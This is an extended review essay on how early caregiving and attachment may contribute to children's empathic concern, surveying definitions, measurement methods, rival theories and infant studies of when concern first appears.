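# Early caregiving, attachment and the development of empathic concern

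## The question and the terms it needs

Empathic concern, which psychologists also call sympathy, is an other-oriented feeling for someone in need that motivates helping. Most children show it by about the age of three, but they differ a good deal. When a boy falls over in a playground, one child may go to pat him while another keeps playing. Developmental psychologists have long proposed that part of this difference comes from how adults cared for the children. On this account, a child whose parents came and comforted her when she cried is more likely to mind when others cry.

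That is a claim about care received. A simpler claim is that having needs of one's own is enough for concern to develop. But every infant gets hungry, cold, tired and frightened, so needs alone cannot explain why one four-year-old comforts the boy and another looks away. Care could help explain it, because some infants get a quick and fitting response nearly every time, others a late one, and others hardly any. Needs might still be a precondition of concern in everybody, but comparing children could not show this, because every child has needs.

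The claim that good care nurtures empathic concern remains in dispute for two main reasons. The first is the evidence on hardship. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments* (Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2026) broadly favours the claim, yet it cites a scoping review of 43 studies of early adversity and empathy in which 15 studies linked adversity with more empathy, 19 with less, and 12 found no effect (the counts add up to 46, so some studies presumably appear twice). Adversity is a broad term, and a child can live through a lot of it with an attentive parent. Still, these mixed results don't fit the view that a hard start simply blunts concern. The second reason is heredity, since parents who respond well to their children also pass on their genes.

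### Concern and its neighbours

Suppose a boy trips, hurts his knee and starts to cry, and a toddler playing nearby starts crying too. This could be emotional contagion, in which a person automatically catches someone else's emotion without needing to understand whose it is. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* (Bulgarelli and Jones, 2023) describes a case from 21 hours of observation in a London nursery. A two-year-old girl sat down next to a boy who had wet himself and was crying loudly on the floor. She cried for about a minute but did nothing for him, then stopped crying and went off to play in the sand while he was still in tears.

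The toddler may instead find the boy's crying hard to bear and attend to her own discomfort, a reaction called personal distress. She might run to her mother or rub her own knee; *Why help others?* gives the example of two-year-olds who stroke their own leg after seeing their mother hurt hers. Personal distress can lead the toddler to help, since comforting the boy stops his crying, but walking away would relieve her distress just as well. Williams, O'Driscoll and Moore (2014), in *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children*, describe an earlier experiment in which undergraduates high in empathic concern helped a person in distress whether or not they could easily escape the situation. Students who mainly wanted relief from their own distress helped less when escape was easy.

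The toddler shows affective empathy if she feels sad with the boy while knowing that the sadness is his. She shows cognitive empathy if she works out that he is upset, and that the cause is his knee and not a lost toy. She can do this without caring at all, just as a child who pushes others over for fun may read their faces very well. *The emergence of human prosociality* notes that knowing how someone feels is not enough for concern, and that concern can arise without shared feeling, for instance when the toddler cannot see the boy's face but imagines how he must feel.

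Finally, she may fetch a plaster. This is prosocial behaviour, meaning any action that benefits another, whatever its motive. She may do it out of concern, because the teacher told her to, or because she hopes for praise.

Researchers do not keep these terms strictly separate. Speidel and colleagues distinguish empathy, sympathy and compassion, but then treat all three as parts of a broader "empathy for others". Many relevant studies report a single empathy score, and it takes effort to find out how much of that score reflects concern.

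### Attachment and the Strange Situation

Much of the research on early care uses the concept of attachment. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants have a system that leads them to seek closeness to a particular caregiver when they sense threat or discomfort. Attachment security is a child's confidence, shown in behaviour, that this caregiver will give comfort and protection. This confidence is specific to each relationship, so a child may be secure with one parent and insecure with the other.

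The standard test is the Strange Situation, which the psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised for infants between about 12 and 20 months old. It has eight episodes of roughly three minutes each, and *Attachment and autism spectrum conditions* gives their order. The caregiver and infant enter an unfamiliar room, and the infant explores it. A stranger comes in and gradually tries to engage the infant. The caregiver leaves and returns, then leaves again, and this time the infant is alone. The stranger comes back, and then the caregiver does.

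Coders look above all at the two reunions, and *Childbirth Experience Associated With Maternal and Paternal Stress During the First Year* has a compact account of what they look for:

- **Secure** infants seek contact, settle, and soon go back to playing.
- **Avoidant** infants ignore the caregiver and attend to the toys.
- **Resistant** infants stay angry and cannot return to play.
- **Disorganised** infants behave in disoriented or contradictory ways, with no consistent strategy for getting comfort.

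Ainsworth also observed families at home. *Disorganized attachment and defense* reports that she came to think avoidant infants wanted their caregiver but had learned that they would probably be rebuffed if they showed distress. On her interpretation, the classification reflects the care an infant has received, and avoidance is easy to mistake for indifference.

*The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of more than 285 studies and 20,720 infant-parent pairs, found that 51.6% of infants were secure, 14.7% avoidant, 10.2% resistant and 23.5% disorganised. Disorganised attachment was more common among maltreated children and those adopted from foster or institutional care. Coders agree fairly well on these classifications. In *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, by Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018),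 two coders gave the same classification to 81% of the recordings they both scored.

The Strange Situation does not measure concern, because nobody in it needs the infant's help. Researchers who want to connect attachment with concern have to measure concern separately.

### How researchers measure concern

The most direct method is to stage an accident. Bullinger, Christner and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood*, tested 362 German and Canadian children aged three to six. An experimenter let a clipboard snap shut on a finger, then acted out pain with seven cues, ten seconds apart. Coders rated from video how much each child tried to find out what was wrong, showed concern in face, voice or gesture, offered comfort, became distressed themselves, or disengaged.

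The children fell into four groups. About 10% showed high concern and a lot of comforting. Another 28% showed about as much concern but comforted far less, averaging 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.16 for the first group. The largest group, 38%, mostly showed distress of their own, and the remaining 24% tended to look away or ignore the experimenter. Counting only hugs and pats would have missed much of the children's concern. The setting has obvious weaknesses because the victim was an adult in a surgical mask whom the children barely knew.

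A staged injury also needs a comparison, because an infant may approach an adult who has gone quiet just to get a response. Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Early empathy development*, had mothers and experimenters in Uganda and the UK act out the same small accident twice, once with signs of pain and once with a neutral face. Infants were much more likely to comfort the adult who seemed to be in pain. Infants' facial expressions are harder to interpret than comforting, since a frown can express concern or the infant's own distress. Vreden and colleagues counted an expression as concern only when the infant was not crying or otherwise plainly distressed, so they presumably still counted some quieter distress as concern.

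Williams and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds either a video of a girl, Jenny, whose dog had run away, or a neutral video of the same girl. The children then divided stickers between Jenny and themselves, and those who had seen the sad video were more generous. Across both groups, generosity correlated with how sad the children thought Jenny was (.39) but hardly at all with how sad they felt themselves (.08). Williams and colleagues use the rating of Jenny's sadness as their measure of concern, but by the definitions above it is closer to cognitive empathy. The experiment is therefore better evidence against personal distress as the motive for sharing than it is for concern as the motive.

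Questionnaires are cheaper, and large studies depend on them. *Empathy Development in Preschoolers With/Without Hearing Loss* describes the Empathy Questionnaire, in which parents answer 19 questions on three scales: emotional contagion, attention to others' feelings, and prosocial behaviour. None of these is quite the same as empathic concern. Adults and older adolescents often fill in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which scores empathic concern and personal distress separately but relies on people's descriptions of themselves.

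Many long-term studies instead use ratings of callous-unemotional traits, usually made by a parent. These traits are low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others. Waller, Wagner and colleagues (2019) pooled the available studies and found that the traits correlate at −.57 with empathy, −.40 with guilt and −.66 with prosocial behaviour. These correlations are substantial, but not strong enough to treat a low score as a high score for concern. A child with a low callous-unemotional score may still feel little for the boy with the hurt knee.

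The items explain some of the gap. *Applying a Network Approach To Characterize Gender Differences in Conduct Problems* lists "works hard" among the reverse-scored items, so a diligent child looks less callous for reasons unrelated to other people. High scores don't always mean coldness either. The review *Is callous always cold?* (2020) found reduced emotional response more consistently under some conditions, such as when the tests used physiological measures, than under others. Low callous-unemotional scores are therefore a proxy for concern, useful when no better measure exists.

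### Correlation, mediation and cause

A correlation, *r*, describes how closely the relationship between two measures follows a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1. Its square, *r*², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The correlation of −.57 between callous-unemotional traits and empathy gives an *r*² of about .32, so roughly two thirds of the variation is unshared.

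Correlations involving early care are usually smaller. Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024) combined 174 studies, with 22,914 participants, and found a correlation of .25 between a caregiver's sensitivity to a child's signals and the child's attachment security. This means the two measures share about 6% of their variance. If both followed a bell curve, about 58% of children with caregivers in the more sensitive half would be in the more secure half, against 42% of the rest. An influence of that size would matter across a population but would predict little about any one child. A secure classification is therefore only a rough indication of the care an infant has had.

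Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How do childhood abuse and neglect affect prosocial behavior?*, surveyed 1,569 Chinese students with an average age of 18. Students who reported more emotional neglect in childhood reported slightly less empathic concern (*r* = −.106, or about 1% of the variation) and less prosocial behaviour. To test whether concern links neglect to prosocial behaviour, Chen and colleagues estimated the path from neglect to concern (−0.109) and the path from concern to prosocial behaviour with neglect held constant (0.284). The product of these, about −0.03, is the part of the association that runs through concern. The direct path from neglect to prosocial behaviour was −0.108, so most of the association did not run through concern.

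This arithmetic does not establish the order of events, because the students answered everything at one time and from memory. A person with little warmth towards others may also remember a colder childhood. Measuring care years before the outcome helps. Wright and colleagues did this to test whether a mother's sensitivity affects callous-unemotional traits through attachment. Sensitivity predicted attachment, but attachment did not predict the traits, so they found no evidence of this pathway.

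Even when the measurements are well timed, a correlation between care and empathy has several possible causes. Care may build empathy. The child may also shape the care, because an infant who settles easily is easier to respond to. Speidel and colleagues cite a study in which boys' concern for others seemed to change how much their mothers reasoned with them. Poverty or stress can strain a parent and also affect the child in other ways. If a mother reports on both care and empathy, her mood can influence both reports, which is why Wright and colleagues adjusted for maternal depression.

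Genetic inheritance is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy* treats responsive parenting as the link between a mother's empathy and her infant's. But an empathic mother may both respond well to her baby and pass on any genes that contribute to her empathy. In families related by birth, the two explanations predict much the same thing.

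### Three rival positions

**Having needs is enough.** On this view, a creature that can be hurt and has to keep itself going can care about others once it can recognise them as similar creatures. Differences in caregiving should then have little effect on a child's concern for others, provided the child survives and develops normally. Some designers of artificial agents rely on this position. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that vulnerability, mortality and a drive for self-maintenance can lead an agent to care for others. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave simulated agents needs of their own, but the agents shared food reliably only when a partner's need also counted towards an agent's own drive.

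**Received care builds concern.** On this view, concern develops from the child's relational history, meaning her accumulated experience of particular people tending, comforting and answering her. In the attachment version given by Speidel and colleagues, sensitive care fosters security, which helps the child regulate her emotions and care for others. The toddler at the sandpit can stay attentive to the boy's distress because adults have repeatedly helped her through her own. If this is right, responsiveness to a child's distress should predict later concern after accounting for genes, improving care should increase concern, and severe deprivation, as in institutional rearing, should reduce it.

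**Concern is largely inherited, and care adjusts its expression.** On this view, children differ mainly because they are born with different dispositions, while upbringing affects when they show concern, towards whom and in what form. If so, identical twins should resemble each other in concern more than fraternal twins do, and adopted children should take after their birth parents. Bulgarelli and Jones compare nativist and learning accounts of how infants come to respond to others' emotions, and think the two can be combined, with experience shaping an early predisposition.

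Mixtures of all three are possible, and needs could be a precondition under any of them. The current disagreement about children is over how much care contributes after accounting for inheritance. Ordinary family studies cannot settle it, because the same parents usually provide both the genes and the care.

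## Theories of how being cared for could produce concern for others

When a mother picks up her crying ten-month-old, he feels better, but it is less obvious why this should make him kinder to a classmate three years later. One could as easily guess that a child who always gets attention comes to expect it and gives little back. Anyone who thinks that care builds concern has to explain how one leads to the other.

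Psychologists have proposed four main ways that being cared for could lead a child to care about others. Care may make her feel secure, teach her to manage distress, show her how to comfort someone, or come with explanations of how other people feel. Attentive parents tend to do all four, so the effects are hard to separate in practice, but each theory leads to different predictions. A separate evolutionary account tries to explain why humans can feel concern for strangers at all.

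### Attachment and the caregiving system

Bowlby explained attachment in terms of behavioural systems. By this he meant inborn programmes that particular cues switch on, that direct behaviour towards a goal, and that switch off once the person reaches it. For the attachment system, the cue is a threat and the goal is closeness to someone who can protect. Bowlby also proposed a caregiving system, for which the cue is another person's need and the goal is that person's relief. When an infant cries, the parent comes, and both systems switch off once the infant settles.

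Shaver, Mikulincer and Cassidy, in *Attachment and prosocial behavior*, propose that the distress of people in the wider social world can also activate the caregiving system. Empathic concern would then be roughly what a person feels while that system is active.

If everyone has both systems, something else has to explain why people differ. Bowlby explained this partly by internal working models, the expectations a child forms about herself and others from repeated dealings with her caregivers. A child whose parents usually come when she cries learns that people help and that she is worth helping, while a child whose parents ignore or rebuff her learns to expect that treatment.

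Some evidence suggests that infants have such expectations. *A Lifespan Perspective on Attachment and Care for Others* (Shaver, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which infants watched a large oval and a small oval, representing a caregiver and a child. The small oval showed distress when the two separated. Securely attached infants looked longer when the large oval failed to respond, and insecure infants looked longer when it did respond. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so the secure infants had apparently expected the caregiver to help.

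But an infant who expects others to help will not necessarily help anyone herself. Shaver and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how a model of others as caring turns into a model of oneself as caring.

The psychologists Mario Mikulincer and Phillip Shaver have an account that partly avoids this problem. They start from Bowlby's idea that threats to oneself are urgent, so an active attachment system holds back the others. The Strange Situation shows this for exploration, since many infants stop playing when the caregiver leaves. Gillath, Shaver and Mikulincer (2005), in *An attachment-theoretical approach to compassion and altruism*, apply the same idea to caregiving. The steps are roughly these:

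1. A person senses a threat, and her attachment system switches on.
2. She judges, perhaps without being aware of it, whether someone she can rely on is available. This can be a person in the room or the memory of one.
3. If so, she feels relief, and her attention is free for other people's needs.
4. If not, she stays preoccupied with her own safety or works to suppress the feeling of need. Either way, she has less to give to anyone else.

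The two main kinds of insecurity should therefore reduce concern in different ways. Anxiously attached people keep appealing for support and notice the slightest sign of danger. Another person's suffering sets off their own worries, and they confuse that person's distress with their own, so they give little help despite feeling strongly. Avoidant people have given up on getting comfort and cope by shutting out need. Someone in distress reminds them of their own weakness, and they may respond with distance, disdainful pity or even contempt. The distressed and disengaged children in Bullinger and colleagues' clipboard test look a little like these two types, but the resemblance does not show that attachment caused their reactions.

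The account also predicts that insecurity matters most when somebody is upset. Gillath and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which avoidant mothers were usually as involved with their infants as secure mothers were, but much less supportive when the infants were distressed.

Gillath and colleagues give another example to support their conclusion that parents' insecurity is a major cause of poor care. More than 90% of adults in families where the mother had maltreated her children were insecure, compared with 60% in a control group of similar social status. This comparison cannot establish a cause, and since most adults in the control group were also insecure, plenty of insecure parents do not maltreat their children.

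If insecurity blocks concern for others from moment to moment, even a brief increase in felt security should increase that concern. Researchers including Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues (*Attachment, caregiving, and altruism*) have tested this by reminding adults of people who support them, a technique called security priming.

On the blocking account, care removes an obstacle to a caregiving system that the child already has, rather than creating her concern. The claim about working models gives care a larger role, because the child's experience supplies some of the content of her concern, such as the belief that people in distress deserve help.

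Jessica Stern and Jude Cassidy published a developmental version of the attachment account in 2018, but Stern had already set out much of the reasoning in *Empathy in Parents and Children* (2016). Empathic parents tend to give sensitive care, which makes their children secure. Secure children expect distress to be met with comfort, read other people's intentions more accurately, and regulate their emotions better. Insecure children may expect avoidance or hostility, and sometimes fail to take in signs that another person is hurt.

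Stern tested the model with 89 preschoolers and their mothers. Securely attached children were more empathic, and mothers' empathy predicted children's empathy on some measures. But attachment did not account for the link between mothers' and children's empathy, so the data supported one step of the model but not the full sequence. A modest indirect effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 89.

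The direction of influence is also open to question. *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* raises the possibility that empathy promotes attachment, because children who understand their friends' feelings are likely to form closer bonds with them. This is more plausible for friendships in later childhood than for a one-year-old's attachment to her mother.

### Learning to manage distress

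A newborn can do little to calm herself. When her father picks her up and rocks her, her arousal falls, and this happens many hundreds of times. Attachment theorists call this coregulation, and they think the child gradually learns to calm herself through it.

The toddler at the sandpit can use this skill when the boy's crying upsets her. If she can keep her own arousal within bounds, she can go on paying attention to him, and her reaction can develop into concern. If she cannot, her attention turns to her own discomfort, and she experiences personal distress. Two children who are equally upset at first could therefore act quite differently.

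The psychologist Nancy Eisenberg has done much of the research behind this account. Emotion Researcher's *Empathy and its Development* describes her work on a precursor of sympathy called effortful control, which is a child's ability to direct attention and hold back unwanted behaviour. Effortful control is partly temperamental, so a child may manage distress well because of how her parents soothed her, what she inherited, or both.

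The account predicts that good care improves emotion regulation, which in turn increases concern for others. It also implies that how parents respond when a child is upset should matter more than how affectionate they are the rest of the time, and some long-term studies measure the two separately. In one study that Shaver and colleagues describe, more secure three-year-olds regulated their emotions better, and children who regulated their emotions better were more empathic. But mothers rated all three traits, so the links could reflect how favorably each mother saw her child overall.

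In *Attachment and the Development of Moral Emotions in Children and Adolescents*, Costa Martins, Santos and colleagues (2021) reviewed ten studies and also concluded that emotion regulation helps to explain the link between attachment and empathy. One result in their review complicates this explanation. Adolescents who regulated their emotions well were the most sensitive to others' feelings if they were low in attachment anxiety, but the least sensitive of all if they were high in it.

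This makes sense if managing emotion is a general skill that people can use for different purposes. The girl in the London nursery controlled her own crying, but then went off to play. Regulation may let a child keep attending to someone else's distress, but she also needs a reason to do so.

### Repeating the comfort received

Children may comfort others by copying what adults have done with them. Shaver and colleagues suggest that children may learn routines of care much as they learn to eat with a spoon or throw a ball. A girl whose father rubs her back when she cries might rub a crying boy's back.

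In 1986, Alan Sroufe and June Fleeson proposed a more developed version, in which a child learns both sides of a relationship. A child who is comforted learns what it is like to be upset and get help, but also what the helper does, and she can later take the helper's role. This is one way to explain how expecting care leads to giving it, which is a gap in the theory of working models.

If children learn both sides of good relationships, they should learn both sides of bad ones too. Shaver and colleagues cite a 1985 study of toddlers in day care, in which abused children never showed concern at another child's distress and often responded with attacks, fear or anger. We would expect the attacks if these children were repeating what adults had done to them, but the fear could be explained at least as well by their being unable to manage their own alarm.

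Copying cannot fully explain concern, because a child can copy a comforting pat without the feeling behind it. Theorists who rely on modelling therefore add internalisation, in which the child adopts as her own a value or motive she first saw in other people. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues argued in 1979 that for this to happen, children must receive empathy from a parent as well as see the parent be kind to others. This suggests a test, because if imitation alone produces concern, a child should learn about as much from watching her mother comfort the neighbour's son as from being comforted herself.

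Stern cites a 2004 review in which the average correlation between parents' and children's empathy was only .07 for mothers and −.01 for fathers. These results seem to count against both modelling and genetic inheritance, since either would lead us to expect empathic parents to have empathic children. Poor measurement is probably part of the reason the correlations were so low. Many of the studies relied on questionnaires about emotional empathy in general, and some asked young children to describe themselves. Stern found more consistent links in studies that measured empathic concern and perspective-taking in mothers and adolescents.

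A mother who is generally empathic may still be short with her own child, so the care the child receives is a better test of these theories than the mother's disposition. Stern, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy across three generations*, followed 184 American adolescents from the age of 13 into their mid-thirties. Teenagers whose mothers gave them more empathic support at 13 showed more empathy for their close friends.

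### Talk and reasoning

The psychologist Martin Hoffman was more interested in what happens when a child causes distress than when she is in distress herself. If a boy pushes another child over, his mother can smack him, turn cold, or tell him that the other child is crying because the push hurt. Hoffman called this kind of explanation induction.

Hoffman thought that explaining to a child how he has hurt someone works in several steps. The explanation draws the child's attention to the victim, whose distress upsets him. He also learns that he caused it, which turns part of the upset into guilt. After many such episodes, he connects hurting people with feeling bad about it, even when no adult is around. Hoffman believed that a parent needs to apply some pressure for this to work, since a child may ignore a mild remark. Too much pressure makes the child worry about his own punishment and forget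 the victim.

Induction is part of Hoffman's wider theory, in which concern matures as children come to understand that others are separate people with feelings of their own. A toddler may offer her favourite blanket to a crying adult because it would comfort the toddler herself, while an older child can work out what the adult would like. Hoffman sees this change as basically cognitive, whereas Eisenberg and others put more emphasis on children's growing ability to manage distress.

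The reasoning account predicts that, among parents who respond equally well to their child's crying, those who talk about feelings will have children who show more concern for others. It also implies that parents' influence on concern starts later, because explanations can have little effect before a child understands speech. Explanations therefore cannot account for differences among young infants.

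In 1974, Mary Ainsworth and two colleagues disputed the need for teaching. They argued that infants are naturally disposed to respond to social signals, and that a responsive mother tends to get a responsive child without deliberate training. Their evidence was about children's obedience to their mothers' requests. Shaver and colleagues extend the argument to concern for others, which they describe as speculation. They also accept that there is considerable evidence for gentle discipline, reasoning and conversation about emotions.

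The two views are easy to combine. Shaver and colleagues cite research by Grazyna Kochanska in which positive parenting improved children's conscience only if the children were securely attached. A child who trusts her mother may be more willing to listen to her.

Parents also teach children whose distress deserves attention, sometimes without meaning to. By age three, children show more concern for an adult whose distress seems proportionate to the harm. Shaver and colleagues suspect that children learn what counts as proportionate from how adults treated their own distress. A girl who was always told that her scraped knees didn't hurt may decide that a boy with a scraped knee has no reason to cry.

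### Concern as an extension of parental care

All four routes depend on the child already being able to be moved by other people's feelings. The usual evolutionary explanation for this capacity starts with the care of offspring. Human infants are helpless for years, and parents who felt little urge to respond to them would have left fewer descendants.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the general condition in the 1960s. A tendency to help relatives can spread when

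*rb* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper, both counted in reproductive success. Relatedness between parent and child is one half, so helping pays if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. For strangers *r* is close to zero, and on this basis alone nobody should help them.

One proposed explanation for why parental care can extend to strangers is that parents respond to cues such as crying and helplessness, which strangers can also give, rather than detecting shared genes. Gillath and colleagues similarly argue that the caregiving system presumably evolved because it helped people's genes to survive, but that its aim is to relieve the other person's distress.

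The psychologist Daniel Batson traces empathic concern to parents' nurturing of their young, which humans can extend to anyone they see as needing care. The neuroscientist Stephanie Preston argues that people are driven to rescue strangers by brain systems related to those that make rodents retrieve stray pups. She expects the urge to be strongest when the victim is helpless and in immediate need, and the observer knows what to do. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy stresses that human mothers had help from fathers, grandmothers and others, so evolution favoured adults who responded to other people's infants.

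The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly says in an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025) that people who look after a baby they did not give birth to begin to show some of the brain patterns found in biological mothers. If so, giving care can strengthen the disposition to care, which is a different claim from saying that receiving care does.

None of this explains why one child in the playground pats the crying boy while another keeps playing. Both descend from a long line of parents whose children survived, and neither this shared inheritance nor the needs common to all infants can explain a difference between them. Children might also inherit different degrees of concern, but that is a further claim.

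The developmental theories have the reverse limitation. They can explain why a well-comforted child shows more concern than a neglected one, but not why comforting a young animal should ever lead it to comfort others. Security could not unblock a caregiving system in an animal that lacked one. In *Developing Moral Sensitivity*, Narvaez (2015) combines evolutionary and developmental explanations. She argues that evolution prepared humans to develop a moral sense, and that care in the first few years influences whether a person's morality becomes mainly self-protective or extends to a wider community.

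### The role of the child's own needs

In most of these theories, a child's needs give other people occasion to care for her but do not themselves produce concern for others. In Mikulincer and Shaver's account, an unmet need hinders concern because it keeps the child's attention on herself. In the regulation account, a child can learn from distress, but only if somebody helps her through it. In the modelling account, she has to need comfort to see how people give it. Hoffman's account of induction hardly mentions her needs, since it usually concerns harm she has done to someone else. In the evolutionary theories, the need that prompts concern is that of the person being helped.

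In *An Aetiology of Recognition*, the philosopher Denham (2021) explores the idea that early attachment underpins empathy, and that moral competence in turn depends on empathy. Denham illustrates the importance of attachment with the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, whose needs nobody meets and who becomes a murderer. The creature laments that no father watched over his infancy and no mother caressed him.

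Yet Shelley's story can also support the opposite view, that concern for others can develop in someone who was never cared for. Nobody has ever cared for the creature when, in the first months of his life, he lives beside a poor family and steals their food at night. He knows what hunger is like, and when he realises that they are going hungry because of him, he stops and starts gathering firewood for them.

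A defender of this view would say that another's pain matters to us because we have felt pain ourselves. Someone who had never felt pain could learn what its signs are and that the proper response is to fetch a plaster. But he would not understand what was bad about the boy's situation, so he would have no reason of his own to mind. Being cared for could not give him this understanding, because comfort means something only to a creature that can suffer. The defender can also cite the studies that linked hardship with more empathy.

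Cassidy, Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Influences on Care for Others*, tested part of this idea with American undergraduates. In the first experiment, 153 students recalled either a time when someone close had hurt their feelings or what they had done and eaten the day before. They then pictured either a person who would comfort them or a classmate they barely knew, and read about Lisa, a middle-aged woman sleeping on the street because a shelter had closed. Recalling hurt lowered empathy for Lisa and increased the desire to avoid helping her, but only among students who had pictured the classmate.

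The second experiment had 154 new students and changed Lisa's story. She was now of college age and homeless because her boyfriend had cheated on her and thrown her out. This time, recalling hurt slightly raised empathy, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Recalling hurt also made students more anxious about whether they could help her properly, unless they had pictured someone comforting.

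Remembering one's own pain may increase concern for people in similar trouble and reduce it for others. The comparison is loose because the second story was also longer and had more in Lisa's own words. The students also reported only their feelings and intentions, so nobody knows whether they would have helped.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that thinking of one's own pain reliably produces concern. They cannot rule out that some experience of pain is necessary, since presumably every student had been hurt at some point, including those who wrote about yesterday's meals. Even if it is necessary, the care theories could still be right about why people who have all felt pain differ so much in their concern for others.

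## Observations of infants: when concern first appears

If being cared for produces concern, the care has to come first. An infant who was concerned by other people's pain after being comforted very little herself would be hard to explain under this theory. So it matters when concern begins, and developmental psychologists' estimates differ by more than a year.

Researchers agree on most of the sequence in which infants begin responding to others' distress. Newborns often cry when they hear other newborns cry. During the first year, infants look intently at people who seem hurt, and some frown or turn sober. A few pat or hug an injured adult between about nine months and a year, and many more do so at 18 months. Speidel and colleagues add that 18-month-olds mostly help people with practical tasks and need prompting to relieve someone's distress, while 30-month-olds relieve distress more readily.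 Researchers disagree about whether the frown of a three- or six-month-old is already concern.

### Newborns' crying

*Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1971 experiment in which three-day-old infants cried more at another newborn's cry than at white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites experiments in which infants could distinguish a recording of their own cry from another infant's. This counts against psychoanalysts' earlier explanation that infants cry in response to others because they cannot tell their own distress from anyone else's.

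The newborns may simply have disliked the noise. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) find it odd that newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry but much less when they hear older infants, who are presumably suffering just as much. They suggest that a newborn's lower-pitched cry may be especially unpleasant to newborns. A sound can upset people without expressing any emotion. In one study, adults rated the unpleasantness of a knife scraping a bottle at 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of a baby's cry at 5.9.

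Ruffman and colleagues showed 52 two-year-olds one-minute videos of infants crying, laughing and babbling, and of a calm infant with white noise on the soundtrack. The toddlers reacted about as negatively to the white noise as to the crying. The 61 adults who watched the same videos were sadder at the crying than at anything else.

Vreden, Renner and their colleagues used a control sound closer to crying, a siren edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. They played crying to 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the UK, and each infant also heard laughter, babbling or the siren. Infants looked and sounded more upset at the crying than at the siren, though only by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The temperature of their noses, a sign of emotional arousal, also changed more during crying than during the siren. It changed about as much during laughter, so it shows that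 infants were aroused but not which emotion they felt.

By the end of the first year, another infant's crying seems to affect infants as more than an unpleasant noise. This is evidence of emotional contagion at ten months, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about newborns. An infant can also become distressed by someone's distress without caring about that person.

### What counts as concern

Hoffman's theory divides the development of empathy into stages. In the first year, infants become upset when others are upset, but they cannot separate the other person's distress from their own. Around the first birthday, they still respond much as if they had been hurt themselves. True concern comes in the second year, once a child understands herself as a separate person. Researchers usually test this self-understanding by putting a red mark on her nose and seeing whether she touches it when she looks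 in a mirror.

Davidov, Zahn-Waxler, Roth-Hanania and Knafo rejected this timetable in *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013). They argued that to feel concern, an infant needs only a basic sense of where she ends and others begin, the kind that lets her tell her own cry from another's, and does not need to recognise herself in a mirror. In their view, young infants can feel either concern or personal distress, depending partly on how well they control their arousal. Comforting comes later because it takes movement and some idea of what to do.

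Hoffman's theory predicts that personal distress is common in the first year and then gives way to concern. Davidov and her colleagues predict instead that concern appears early and grows gradually, while personal distress stays low throughout.

*Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) reported modest concern before the first birthday, but its sample was only 37 infants. *Caring babies* (Davidov, Paz and colleagues, 2020) followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months of age. At each home visit, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the infant watched a video of a baby crying. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a science textbook and the infant watched a video of a baby babbling.

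Coders scored concern from 0 to 3. The infant had to be looking at the victim with a sober, sad or furrowed face. A sympathetic sound or a lean towards the victim could raise the score, and a very fleeting expression received half a point. They scored curiosity separately as inquiry, which included staring hard at the victim or looking back and forth between her face and the injured finger. They counted fussing, whimpering and crying as the infant's own distress.

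Three-month-olds scored higher for concern when someone was in distress than during the neutral episodes, but showed no more distress of their own. The differences were small in absolute terms, and 39% of the infants averaged half a point or less. Sixty-nine percent also smiled during at least one of the three distress episodes. Davidov and colleagues think some of these smiles came from confusion and others were attempts to engage the victim, since smiling was not associated with lower concern.

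In *When do children begin to care for others?*, Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024) objected that a mother reading a textbook is a poor comparison, because nothing surprising or emotional happens. They followed 127 infants from six to 18 months and compared their responses to an experimenter crying in pain and to the same experimenter laughing loudly at a book. They used Davidov and colleagues' coding scheme so that the two studies' results could be compared.

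| Age in months | Davidov: distress | Davidov: neutral | Paulus: crying | Paulus: laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 1.10 | – | – | – |
| 14 | – | – | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 1.29 | – | 1.22 | 0.07 |

The table gives average concern scores. Those for Paulus and colleagues after six months come from adding their estimated changes to the starting score.

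The studies' results are similar at 18 months but differ widely at six months, so the dispute is about more than how to interpret the same behaviour. Staging may explain part of the gap. Davidov's experimenter sat down right in front of the infant, while Paulus's bumped her foot about two metres away, a long way for a six-month-old. Davidov's coders also used half points, while Paulus and colleagues describe only whole points.

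Paulus and colleagues do not accept the early scores as concern, partly because a furrowed brow can also mean surprise. At six months, infants who scored higher for concern also tended to show more distress themselves (*r* = .42 with the experimenter), which suggests that the scale was partly measuring contagion. Infants' concern for their mother was unrelated to their concern for the experimenter until 18 months, whereas a general capacity for concern should appear with both. Inquiry was no better a sign of empathy, since ten-month-olds showed more of it towards the laughing adult than the crying one.

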